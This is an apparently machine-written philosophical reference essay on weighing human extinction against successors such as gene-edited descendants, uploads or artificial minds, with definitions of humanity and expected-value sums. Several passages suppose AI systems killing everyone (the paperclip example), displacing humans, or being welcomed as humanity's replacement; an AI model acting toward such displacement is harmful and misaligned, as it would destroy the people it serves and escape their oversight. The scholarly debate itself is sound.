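# Human extinction or a successor to humanity: how to weigh them when choosing transformative technologies

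## What is the choice between a successor and extinction?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. Some technologies could make it possible for the species to disappear but leave a successor, rather than the empty world that the phrase usually suggests. A successor is a being or population that comes after humans and carries on something of theirs, whether by descent, by design, or by inheriting their culture and values. Gene editing could, over enough generations, turn our descendants into a different species. Some people hope to copy human minds onto computers, and others want to build artificial minds that could manage without humans. These are transformative technologies, meaning technologies that could change what human beings are, create minds that take their place, or determine whether anyone survives.

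A society that decides whether to develop such a technology is shifting the odds among four outcomes:

- Humans continue much as they are.
- Humans continue in altered form, perhaps healthier or longer-lived, but still human.
- Successors continue without humans.
- Nothing continues: there are no humans and no successors.

"Nothing" here means that neither humans nor successors survive, though other species, such as mice and oak trees, might thrive. The Oxford philosopher Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that an engineered pandemic could kill every human and still spare distantly related animals, because pathogens rarely jump between genetically distant species. There is also no clear line between altered humans and successors, and humans might live on beside their successors, which counts here as humans continuing.

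### Three technologies

If parents use gene editing to remove a hereditary disease from their embryos, and their grandchildren inherit the change, a future with altered humans becomes more likely and a future with unaltered humans less likely. Hardly anything else changes. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher and historian Torres (2023) imagines more ambitious editing that produces a new species within a generation or two, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. The successors would then continue without humans, although all of them would have human ancestors.

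Mind uploading would start with a brain scan detailed enough for a computer to reproduce the brain's workings. The resulting mind is called an upload. Mogensen imagines a far future in which no human organism remains, but billions upon billions of minds run on computers, all derived from scans of people long dead, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. A virus that killed every human body would leave these minds running as long as their computers had power. So uploading could shift probability from "nothing continues" to "successors continue". It could also make human survival less likely, if people upload themselves instead of having children. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that the uploaded people would not have survived, because anyone could copy the program and run one copy in France and another in China, and a single self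 cannot be in both places. Torres also doubts that we know an upload would be conscious.

Artificial minds, built from scratch and not from anyone's brain, could make human survival, a successor or extinction more likely. A system that spotted new epidemics early would improve humanity's chances of survival. A population of capable machines might gradually take over while human numbers dwindle. A machine with a badly chosen goal might kill everyone. The standard example is a machine that uses human bodies as raw material because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

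These shifts can bring two similar-sounding aims into conflict, preventing final extinction (the outcome in which nothing continues) and preserving present humans. In an invented example, humans without a self-sufficient colony of artificial minds have a 90 percent chance of lasting the next few centuries and a 10 percent chance of vanishing with no successor. Building the colony cuts the chance that nothing continues to 2 percent, because the colony would outlast most disasters. It also creates a 28 percent chance that the colony displaces humans, and lowers humans' own chance of surviving to 70 percent. Two people who agree on all these probabilities can still make opposite choices. Someone who mainly wants *something* to continue will build the colony, because the chance of that rises from 90 to 98 percent, while someone who mainly wants humans to continue will refuse, because their chance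 falls from 90 to 70 percent.

### Kinds of extinction

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes two things that could be bad about extinction: going extinct, the process by which the last humans disappear, and being extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Two people might agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity, but for different reasons. One might mean only that about eight billion people would suffer and die early. The other might also be thinking of everyone who would now never live, a number the astronomer Carl Sagan once put at 500 trillion if humanity would otherwise have lasted another ten million years.

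The distinction between going extinct and being extinct is easiest to see when the process does no harm. Suppose everybody freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies old and contented. If something bad has still happened, it is that humanity no longer exists, since nothing was wrong with the process.

A successor is relevant to only one of these. It might continue science or music, or simply ensure that there are still creatures who enjoy their lives, and so make up for some of what is bad about being extinct. But it cannot give back the years lost by anyone who died as humanity went extinct. If machines murdered everyone and then flourished, the universe might end up in the same state as if they had inherited the Earth from a last generation that chose to have no children, but what happened to the people would be very different.

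Philosophers also distinguish extinctions by what comes afterwards. Torres counts at least six kinds, of which four matter here.

Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* permanently ceases to exist, whether or not successors remain. It would happen, for example, if the last human died in a world run by uploaded minds.

Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist for good and leaves no successor, for example because an engineered virus kills everyone before anyone has created a successor. Every final extinction is therefore also terminal, but a terminal extinction that leaves a successor is not final.

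Phyletic extinction happens when a species ends by changing into another. Gene editing might bring this about over many generations without anyone dying early, leaving a thriving population that no biologist would classify as *Homo sapiens*. Recently Extinct Species' *Defining Extinction* explains that it is largely a matter of judgement how many of its defining traits a population must lose before the old species counts as extinct.

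Normative extinction happens when successors exist but lack something that made humanity worth continuing. The usual example is a civilisation of machines that trade, write poems and do research but feel nothing.

This last kind differs from the others because it depends on a value judgement. Two people could know everything about the machines and still disagree about whether a normative extinction had taken place, because they disagree about what made humanity worth continuing. The paperclip machine is an easier case. Torres classes it as a terminal extinction but not a final one, since the machine is itself a successor. Torres also classes it as a normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips contains nothing anyone should want. Something can therefore count as a successor without preserving anything of value.

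Torres uses these distinctions polemically, to charge that many technologists who warn against "human extinction" mean only final or normative extinction and would be content to see *Homo sapiens* disappear. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* grants that many of them never say the species should end and are merely indifferent to whether it survives once successors arrive, but argues that the difference hardly matters in practice because successors would have little reason to spend resources on keeping humans around. That prediction is contestable, but the vocabulary is useful whether or not it is right.

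### Putting the outcomes on one scale

One way to compare the four outcomes is by welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Welfare is positive if the life is worth living, and negative if the life is so bad that it is not. Other things may also make one future better than another, since some people value knowledge, beauty or justice for their own sake.

People also disagree about whose good is at stake. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In the narrow form, only people who will exist whatever we choose count. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better even if it is better for no particular person. In the earlier example, where everyone freely stays childless, someone with an impersonal view can say that a future full of happy people would have been better. Someone with a narrow person-affecting view would reply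 that the happiness of those people can't make that future better, because whether they exist depends on what we choose.

Nobody knows which outcome a technology will bring, so we have to consider how likely each outcome is as well as how valuable it would be. The standard way to combine the two is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a 50 percent chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives saved.

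To do the same with successors, we need a number for how good their future would be. Let final extinction be 0 and continued human life be 1. The relative value of a successor, *r*, is the value on that scale of a future with successors and no humans. The scale is this reference's own device, and readers will not find it in the works it discusses. Written out, with S for the value of the successors' future, H for that of continued human life and E for that of final extinction:

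r = (S − E) / (H − E)

In the colony example, not building the colony has an expected value of 0.90, and building it has an expected value of 0.70 + 0.28*r*. Building is better if *r* is greater than about 0.71. So someone who thinks a future of artificial minds is worth half as much as a human one should not build the colony, while someone who thinks it is worth nine tenths as much should. Because *r* measures only the value of the future after the change, if the colony would displace humans by killing them, those deaths have to be counted separately. A future of altered humans would need a separate value of *r*.

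*r* depends on the successor. The same person might give gene-edited descendants 0.95, uploads 0.6 and the paperclip machine 0. Anyone who thinks nothing has value without consciousness will also give 0 to a civilisation of non-conscious machines, however intelligent.

The value of *r* can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some people think that successors could be better than we are, which puts *r* above 1. Torres quotes several of them, including the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives, and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who regards digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. But *r* is negative if the successors' future would be worse than no future. This is a real possibility for minds that run on computers. Mogensen mentions the thought that such minds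 could make history either extremely good or extremely bad, partly because they would be so easy to copy.

The scale also does not work when the outcomes cannot be compared on a single scale. A person might think that human life and the life of uploads are both valuable, but in ways so different that no amount of one equals a given amount of the other, in which case *r* does not exist. Someone else might accept the numbers and still hold that it would be wrong to let humanity be replaced, whatever the replacement was worth. Mogensen leaves room for this view by assuming only that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what we ought to do.

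The scale also fails for anyone who ranks extinction above survival. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more people. Another philosopher, Todd May, takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because of the torment people inflict on animals. Even someone who rejects both views might well think extinction better in the case that Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, calls Hell on Earth, where every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. If H is lower than E, the bottom half of the fraction is negative and the scale is reversed, so an *r* of 2 would mean that the successors' future was twice as bad as the human one. If H and E are equal, *r* is undefined because we would be dividing by zero. This happens for someone who thinks that only the process of going extinct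 can be bad, and that the state afterwards is no better or worse than survival.

The 1 on the scale stands for an expectation that human survival will be good, and perhaps an optimistic one. Near the end of his last major work, the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will".

### How the question arose

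For most of Western history, hardly anyone asked about this choice because hardly anyone thought humans could die out. Torres attributes this to the doctrine of the Great Chain of Being, which held that no kind of creature could ever disappear from creation, and to the Christian expectation that the end of the world would begin eternal life. The first belief collapsed in the early nineteenth century, when the naturalist Georges Cuvier and others showed that species do disappear. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that one person's celibacy is not obviously wrong, but that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit revived the subject in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent. For both philosophers, the alternative to human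 life was an empty world. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a different alternative in *Mind Children* (1988), predicting that humanity's "artificial progeny" would displace it. He welcomed this, writing as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century".

From 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these strands together as existential risk, which covers extinction but also any permanent and drastic loss of what intelligent life could have become. As Finneron-Burns recounts, his 2002 scenarios already included some in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Bostrom later defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, so by his definition a civilisation of machines could count as the survival of humanity. He also argued that it might be an existential catastrophe if human nature could never be transformed.

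## What has to survive for humanity to continue?

Philosophers who write about extinction use the word "humanity" in at least six ways, and whether a civilisation of machines could count as humanity surviving depends on which one is meant. If an asteroid killed everything on Earth that can think or feel, humanity would end under all six definitions. In most other cases the answer depends on the definition, and the decision whether to build a technology may depend on it too.

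### Six definitions

The simplest definition, found in the dictionary, is that humanity is all the human beings alive. Finneron-Burns starts with it because it is probably what a random person would say. By this definition, humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies, just as the dodo went extinct when the last dodo died.

Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the human species. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species picks out what is valuable. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe and might be a great improvement. Read literally, his definition does not require consciousness and would even cover an intelligent species that evolved from raccoons ten million years after the last human died, though Bostrom has written elsewhere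 that such a species would not be part of humanity's future.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, also defines humanity more broadly than the species, but for a different reason. In *The Precipice* (2020) he writes that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that if we somehow create new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. A moral agent can recognize a moral reason, such as a reason to keep a promise, and act on it, which even a machine that is brilliant at chemistry might be unable to do.

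A footnote in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines "human" to include *Homo sapiens* and any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if those descendants are not biological. Moral status concerns how much a being's interests count rather than what it can do, so a newborn baby has moral status without yet being a moral agent. The paper cites estimates of 10³⁶ future lives if civilisation fills the Milky Way without digital minds and 10⁴⁵ with them, so counting digital minds as human can multiply the number of future humans by a billion.

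Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the definition of an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then revises it. Something will end our species eventually, if only the heat death of the universe, so she counts only extinction that comes too early. She also broadens the definition beyond our species. She thinks humans are special because of their intelligence and their high degree of sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), and another species with both could take our place without catastrophe, at least from an impartial point of view. This life need not be on Earth, because people who had moved to comfortable settlements on other planets would not have gone extinct. But it must have originated on Earth, because if everything that began here died out, the survival of unrelated aliens would not make that any less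 of an extinction. Her final definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

Greaves says in a footnote that if machines that felt nothing took over and humans died out, this need not be a catastrophe, provided the machines later created large numbers of beings with good lives. Until they did, nothing from Earth would be both intelligent and sentient, so under her definition an extinction would already have happened. Greaves mainly wants to protect large numbers of good lives, and intelligent, sentient life is the most likely way to get them.

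Finneron-Burns adopts the most demanding definition, which requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She accepts that anyone who insists on bodies must explain why they matter, since a machine might reason and flourish without a human body. One explanation she offers, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that we care that our own kind is doing these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

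### Four test cases

Finneron-Burns compares definitions by asking what they imply about four cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves a handful of survivors, perhaps only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so people live on but can no longer use complex language, compose music or do science. In the third, Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched. In the fourth, uploads or conscious artificial minds replace all humans and continue science, culture and emotional life.

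The table applies each definition as literally as possible. Among the writers it covers, only Finneron-Burns had these cases in mind, so most of the verdicts are inferences.

| Definition of humanity | A few last survivors | Virus that removes reason | Universal misery | Uploads or machines replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living members of *Homo sapiens* | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends |
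| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Continues | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Humans and any new moral agents (Ord) | Continues | Unclear | Continues | Continues, if they are moral agents |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues, if their status is comparable |
| Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (Greaves) | Continues | Ends | Continues | Continues, if they are sentient |
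| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

Ord's view of the virus is unclear because its victims are still human but have lost the moral agency that leads him to single humans out.

The six definitions don't all agree on any single case. But saying that humanity "continues" does not mean that things are going well. Bostrom calls a future in which a small population ekes out a miserable existence an existential catastrophe, and Greaves later widens her own definition to cover a permanent worldwide tyranny. Both would agree with Finneron-Burns that Hell on Earth is terrible, but they wouldn't say that humanity has ended.

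Their way of putting it seems better. Suppose the tyranny in Hell on Earth collapses after eighty years and the grandchildren of its victims prosper. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity went extinct and then came back, even though people never stopped having children. She could reply that only permanent misery ends humanity, but then nobody living under the tyranny could tell whether humanity still existed. Greaves points out a similar difficulty with defining existential catastrophe by how things eventually turn out. It is clearer to say that humanity has survived in a dreadful state, and to ask separately whether that is better than extinction.

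In the fourth case, the definition of humanity doesn't determine *r*. Someone can agree that uploads are not humanity and still put *r* at 0.9. Finneron-Burns concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, which amounts to giving uploads and machines an *r* of 0. On Greaves's impartial view, machines that matched us in intelligence and sentience, and lived as well as we do, could have an *r* close to 1.

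### One aim, two policies

People who agree that we should prevent human extinction may want opposite things because they define it differently. In the earlier example, the colony of artificial minds lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent under Bostrom's definition, but raises it from 10 percent to 30 percent if extinction means the end of our species.

Both meanings are in use. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts Bostrom's wording with that of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website described an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Finneron-Burns shows that the two meanings can lead to very different priorities. Humans will almost certainly go extinct at some point. If all that matters is that science, art and flourishing continue, then perhaps we should spend less effort on postponing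 extinction and more on making sure that conscious machines or uploads are ready to carry on, though somebody who cares about the species would see that as giving up.

The ambiguity is often harmless. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) mention the possibility that emulated minds continue after no biological humans remain, and decline to say whether humanity would then be extinct. They suspect that the answer makes little difference to most current approaches to safety, but add that it could become important. The same seems true of much other work, such as trying to stop an engineered pandemic, which doesn't require a definition of humanity. The definition matters when a technology raises the chance that humans or some successor will survive but lowers the chance that humans will.

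### What makes a later population the same humanity?

Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years, but nobody thinks humanity will have ended for that reason. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow as the old ones die. But if someone felled an ancient oak wood and planted Christmas trees on the site, most people would say the old wood had gone. It is hard to say what would make later beings a continuation of humanity rather than a replacement for it.

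One answer is biological descent. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, more like one particular family than like a chemical element. Copper is copper wherever it occurs, but an animal belongs to a species only if it is part of the right lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* gives the example of a son's best friend, who would not join the family by looking exactly like the son. On this view no trait is required to be human, and a baby born without the capacity to reason is human because of her ancestry. *Homo sapiens* is then the proper name of one lineage, and according to TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy*, humans could never arise again if they all disappeared next year. Creatures exactly like us that evolved on another planet would not be human.

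Uploads and artificial minds are clearly not human by this test, since no human gives birth to them. But descent can't be the whole answer, because a lineage can pass through many species. We descend from fish, but our existence doesn't mean that those species of fish survived. Biologists need another test to decide when one species has become another, and they have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species". The bioethicist Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, identifies three common elements: shared ancestry, similar genomes, and the potential to interbreed.

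Gene editing could remove the last two and leave the first intact. Rueda describes parents who give their children heritable changes, perhaps including genes from other animals for greater physical abilities. Over many generations, the edited genomes would diverge from ours until edited and unedited people could no longer have children together. No particular baby would be the first member of the new species, because speciation is nearly always slow and, as Hull argued, has no principled boundary.

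Not everyone accepts that species are individuals. The philosopher Michael Devitt holds that a species has an inner essence, a cluster of properties that explains why its members typically have the traits they do. On that view, the lookalikes on another planet might be human. *Species individualism* (Xu and Lei, 2025) continued the debate fifty years after it began. But settling it would not tell us which technologies to choose, because edited people would have just as much reason to go on living if biologists proved that they belonged to a new species.

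Gradual change does not guarantee that humanity continues. Each generation could closely resemble its parents, with no moment at which strangers take over, and after thirty generations the descendants could still be beings who feel nothing at all. A sudden change need not end humanity, either. If everyone woke up tomorrow immune to cancer, human life would have changed a great deal overnight, but nobody would say that humanity had ended. The main advantage of going slowly is that people have time to notice a mistake and turn back.

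Finneron-Burns takes another case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which human descent is unbroken but people inherit no culture or memory. Each generation starts from scratch and does not know that earlier people ever existed. Frick says that the species survives in this case but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

This can't mean that later people have to remember earlier ones directly. *Homo sapiens* is more than 200,000 years old and recorded history only about 5,000, so we know almost nothing about the lives of most generations before us. We are linked to them by a chain of generations, each of which learned to speak from the one before. Philosophers of personal identity call two people at different times psychologically *connected* if their minds are similar enough and the later mind depends on the earlier one in the right way, according to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare.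 The two are psychologically *continuous* if a chain of such connections joins them. A woman of eighty may have little in common with the girl she was at five, but an unbroken chain of connections still joins them. Our cultural link to the first humans is similar, with a great deal of continuity and rather little connectedness.

Culture alone isn't enough either. Suppose that long after humans die out, aliens find our libraries and come to love Bach and cricket. Much of our culture would have survived, but it would be strange to say that humanity had. One difference between these aliens and our descendants is that no human raised them. People who built artificial minds, taught them for years and handed over their own unfinished work to them would be much more like parents.

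An heir could know our history perfectly and care about nothing we cared about, so perhaps it also has to share our values. Rueda worries about this with posthumans, beings enhanced so far that we could no longer consider them human. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thinks posthumans might mostly value things we are unable to care about. But we can hardly insist on the same values, because humans have changed theirs. If humanity ended whenever most people changed their minds about something important, it would have ended when they came to reject slavery. Ord's idea of moral agency suggests a more reasonable requirement, that later beings can still respond to moral reasons. Their values might then differ from ours because they had thought and argued about them, which is very different from a change caused by a copying error or the side effect of an edit made for another purpose.

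The last candidate is the survival of the individuals themselves. Humanity plainly doesn't need this, since it has always continued through new people, but it might be enough. If everyone uploaded and uploading preserved the person, it would be odd to say that humanity had ended while all its members still existed. But if uploading doesn't preserve the person, everyone would have died and left a copy.

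### Three routes to the same population

These criteria can lead to different conclusions about three imagined histories that end with the same population. In each, ten billion beings live on Earth in the year 3000, and none of them are *Homo sapiens*. Their bodies, abilities, beliefs about the past and way of life are the same in all three histories.

In the first history, parents edit their children's genes for thirty generations. In the second, everyone alive uploads within a year, and the uploads later move into manufactured bodies. In the third, people build artificial minds, give them the same kind of manufactured bodies and teach them everything they can. The people have no more children of their own, and the last of them die of old age.

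| Criterion | Gene editing | Uploading | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | Yes | No | No |
| Gradual change | Yes | No | Partly, since humans and machines overlap for a lifetime |
| Inherited culture and memory | Yes, through upbringing | Yes, including personal memories | Yes, through teaching |
| Shared values | Same in all three | Same in all three | Same in all three |
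| Survival of the people alive at the start | No | Yes, if an upload is the same person | No |

The final populations are identical, so they share our values to the same degree and differ only in how they came about. Someone who regards the edited people as humanity's continuation and the artificial minds as its replacement must therefore be relying mainly on descent and gradual change. That view is possible, and descent matters a great deal to many people in ordinary families. But adoptive parents do not usually think that strangers have cut their line short. Someone who judges a future only by the lives in it has to rank all three populations equally once the transition is over.

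The transitions themselves differ in the harm they do. In the first and third histories, everyone lives out a normal life. In the second, if an upload is only a copy, billions of people die in one year, having agreed to be uploaded without knowing it would kill them. Those deaths count separately from *r*.

In reality the three technologies would have different outcomes, and the similarity of values would then matter a good deal. Values could change greatly over thirty generations of gene editing, although it may look like the conservative choice because it works through ordinary parents and children. People thirty generations ago, in the Middle Ages, belonged to our species, but many of their views about kings, heretics and women would appal most of us. Edited brains would add to the changes that time brings anyway. Uploading, if it works, would at first change outlooks far less than having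 children does, because an upload already has the opinions of the person it came from. The values of artificial minds would depend almost entirely on who built and taught them.

### Continuity by degrees

Asking which of these populations would *really* be humanity assumes there must be an answer. Parfit doubted the same assumption about persons. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) sets out the two views he distinguished. On the intuitive view, a future person either is you or is not, so if surgeons replaced half your brain with silicon circuits, either you would wake up afterwards or someone else would. On Parfit's own view, a person's survival consists in certain continuities, such as memory and character, which come in degrees. In the middle cases, there may be no answer to whether the same person still exists.

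He thought persons are like nations in this respect. Whether England after the Norman Conquest was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity of population, territory, culture and politics we require, and our choice is bound to be partly arbitrary.

Parfit's view is easier to accept about humanity than about persons. People resist it in their own case because it seems there must be a fact about whether *I* will be the one who wakes up. But humanity has no single stream of experience that must either go on or stop. Once we know who descended from whom, what they remembered, what they valued and which individuals survived, it is hard to see what else there could be to know about whether humanity continued.

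Degrees can mount up over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation keeps 98 percent of what connected the previous one to the people at the start, and that nothing lost ever comes back. After thirty generations the remaining connectedness is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

or a little over half, although no generation ever broke with its parents. If each generation kept 95 percent, only about 21 percent would be left. Real traits do not all fade at one steady rate, and a capacity such as language might last unchanged while customs vanished. But the sum shows how a population can have unbroken continuity with us and still have lost much of its connectedness.

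Parfit also argued that identity is not what matters. In one of Weir's examples, your mind is transferred to a single computer, and we assume the upload is you. If technicians also transfer it to a second computer, Torres's problem of the two copies arises. Both uploads have an equal claim to be you, so it seems that neither is. If identity were what mattered, you should welcome the first procedure and dread the second. Parfit thought this absurd, since a second upload somewhere else takes nothing away from the first. He concluded that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival".

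A population can also branch. Rueda thinks that humans and posthumans would probably live at the same time. Suppose that half of humanity edits its genes and the other half refuses, until the two can no longer interbreed. The entomologist Willi Hennig held that a species goes extinct when it splits in two, because both daughter species stand in the same relation to the parent. By his rule, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even if the unedited half had not changed. The rule may be sensible for classifying species, but extinction in this sense would be no reason to mourn. Whether anything important had been lost would depend on how the two groups live and how much they have kept of what was worth keeping.

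Weir explains that Parfit also thought the continuities deserve only modest concern compared with the value we normally place on survival, and that this concern should shrink as they weaken. Weir finds the argument hard to resist, although several philosophers have tried. Applied to humanity, it would suggest that we care too much about whether humanity continues.

That does not follow so easily. Parfit's argument about persons works by taking away our belief in a deep fact about who will wake up. Most people never believed in such a fact about their country, and they cared about it anyway. The same can be true of humanity. The argument does show that the value of continuing need not vanish all at once when a definition stops applying. But we cannot infer *r* from the degree of continuity alone. A successor that kept nine tenths of our traits but lost consciousness would have lost more than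 a tenth of what mattered, and one with very little of our culture might still have excellent lives.

### Where to draw the line

Some may object that treating humanity's survival as a matter of degree is useless for policy. An official who must approve or refuse an embryo edit learns little from being told that humanity will continue to degree 0.7. Worse, if humanity doesn't end at any definite point, it may seem that nobody ever has to stop making changes.

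But laws often draw sharp lines through gradual changes. People mature gradually, for example, and a voting age is still useful. The exact age is somewhat arbitrary, but 18 is defensible, while 5 and 60 are not. For gene editing, a government might draw the line at changes that would stop people from having children with unedited partners. Scientists could at least investigate whether a change would do this, and it affects whether there will be one human population or two. Other decisions don't need a line. Someone comparing expected values can assign a successor a value of 0.7 without first deciding whether to call it human.

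The worry about never stopping is more serious. If each generation compares its children only with itself, it will find that they keep 98 percent and will approve the change. The remedy is to measure from a fixed starting point, such as the people alive when the editing began, and to limit the total change. The twentieth generation may not respect that limit, though, because the decision will then be theirs, and they may see no reason to stay close to ancestors they regard as sickly and unintelligent. They might be right. The people who begin the process can try to keep the early changes reversible, but they cannot decide for the twentieth generation whether to reverse them.

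## Why would extinction be bad, and would a successor make up for it?

If humanity went extinct, a successor might make up for some of what would be missing afterwards, but it could not give back the years lost by the people who died in the extinction. How much it could make up for depends on why extinction would be bad, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three families of answers

Torres sorts the answers into three families. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so a voluntary and painless extinction would not be bad. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications, but still wants to do a great deal to prevent extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have more victims than any other.

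On a *further-loss view*, extinction is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as happy lives or scientific discoveries. Many people who hold such a view think these later losses are far worse than the deaths. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations.

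On a *pro-extinction view*, a world without humans would be better than a world with them. Hardly anyone who believes this wants to kill people. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and accepts only the second. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters want to spare the rest of nature, has the motto "May we live long and die out".

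Someone with an equivalence view sees no need for a successor to replace us, because they think nothing further is lost once the last people have died. Someone with a pro-extinction view might welcome a successor, depending on why they object to humans. If they object to the harm we do to animals, they would see uploads living on a little solar power as an improvement. But the nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann objected to conscious existence itself and hoped science would eventually discover how to end all life in the universe, so he would have wanted the uploads to end too.

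### Peace, 99 percent and 100 percent

The best-known argument for a further-loss view is Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would think the opposite.

With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million deaths. Parfit's ranking makes sense only if those last 80 million people matter for a reason other than their number, which is that everyone who might live afterwards depends on them. If Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people is right, the survivors' descendants would outnumber the war's dead by more than 60,000 to one.

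The comparison therefore assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they might fail, the 99 percent war endangers the future as well. Let *p* be the probability that they recover and *F* the number of future lives. Suppose also that peace would make the future secure, and that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. Then killing the last 1 percent is worse than killing the first 99 percent if

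0.08 billion + pF > 7.92 billion + (1 − p)F

When *F* is 500 trillion, this is true as long as *p* is slightly more than one half. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people, so 80 million survivors would probably have enough mates. Whether they would have enough food is less certain.

Parfit's ranking also assumes that the future would be good and that humanity would leave no successor. Suppose that uploads outlive the war that kills everyone, and that humanity would certainly recover from the war that kills 99 percent. The loss from killing the last 1 percent is then 80 million deaths plus (1 − *r*)*F*. If *r* is exactly 1, the loss is only the deaths, and Parfit's ranking reverses. But if *r* is 0.9, the missing tenth of the future is equivalent to 50 trillion lives, still more than 6,000 times the number who die in the 99 percent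 war. If the future is that large, a successor has to be almost exactly as good as humanity to change the ranking.

Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes studies in which psychologists asked lay people to make this kind of comparison. The participants tended to disagree with Parfit because they judged the outcomes by their immediate harm. Fairly small changes to the question made more of them think about the long term, and when they were told to assume an extraordinarily long and good future, most focused mainly on the long-term consequences. So some people who disagree with Parfit may be thinking of the immediate deaths rather than denying that the future has value. The studies don't show that he was right, though, because the assumption that changed people's minds is itself disputed.

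### What a successor could replace

People who hold a further-loss view disagree about what the further loss is. A successor might make up for it on one account but not on another.

**The last generation.** A successor can't undo the deaths, but it might relieve some of the last generation's distress. The last humans could not comfort each other, as people in trouble often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Even a peaceful extinction might be grim, because the last people would grow old with nobody younger to produce their food or look after them. Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, allows that creating a few more people might be justified to spare the final generation some of this misery. Machines could look after them instead, but that gives us no reason to want the machines to keep running after the last person dies.

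**Future welfare** is the easiest loss for a successor to make up for. If we regret only that trillions of happy lives will never happen, trillions of equally happy uploads would fully replace them. Whether lives that never begin are a loss at all is a question for population ethics, but adding up happiness in this way is also open to doubt. The philosopher Owen Clifton objects that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, in a 2025 paper whose abstract Queen's University published. A trillion people whose lives under a tyranny are just worth living could have more happiness in total than a billion free people whose lives are wonderful. This is awkward when the successors are uploads, because making more copies could improve the future on this measure.

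**Science, art and moral progress.** Finneron-Burns quotes Parfit's description of people who care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, which Sidgwick called the "ideal goods". For them, extinction would be so bad because the highest achievements are still to come. A successor could continue science, since a proof is correct whoever finds it. Art would be harder to continue. Machines could look after our museums and write symphonies, but people value making art as well as the finished works. Scheffler, a philosopher who writes about why we care about future generations, lists graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes among the things that would disappear with us. Uploads who remembered their families might keep these up. Machines built from scratch would have no such memories and would need other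 reasons to do so.

**Moral agents.** Ord fears that without us there would be nobody left who can look at the world and decide to do what is best. Any successor that could do this would prevent that loss, even with a small population, because Ord's concern is that no such beings would remain. Less would be lost if moral agents exist on other planets. But moral agents can behave terribly, and there would be little reason to be glad that moral agency survived in a successor that fully understood why cruelty is wrong and was cruel anyway.

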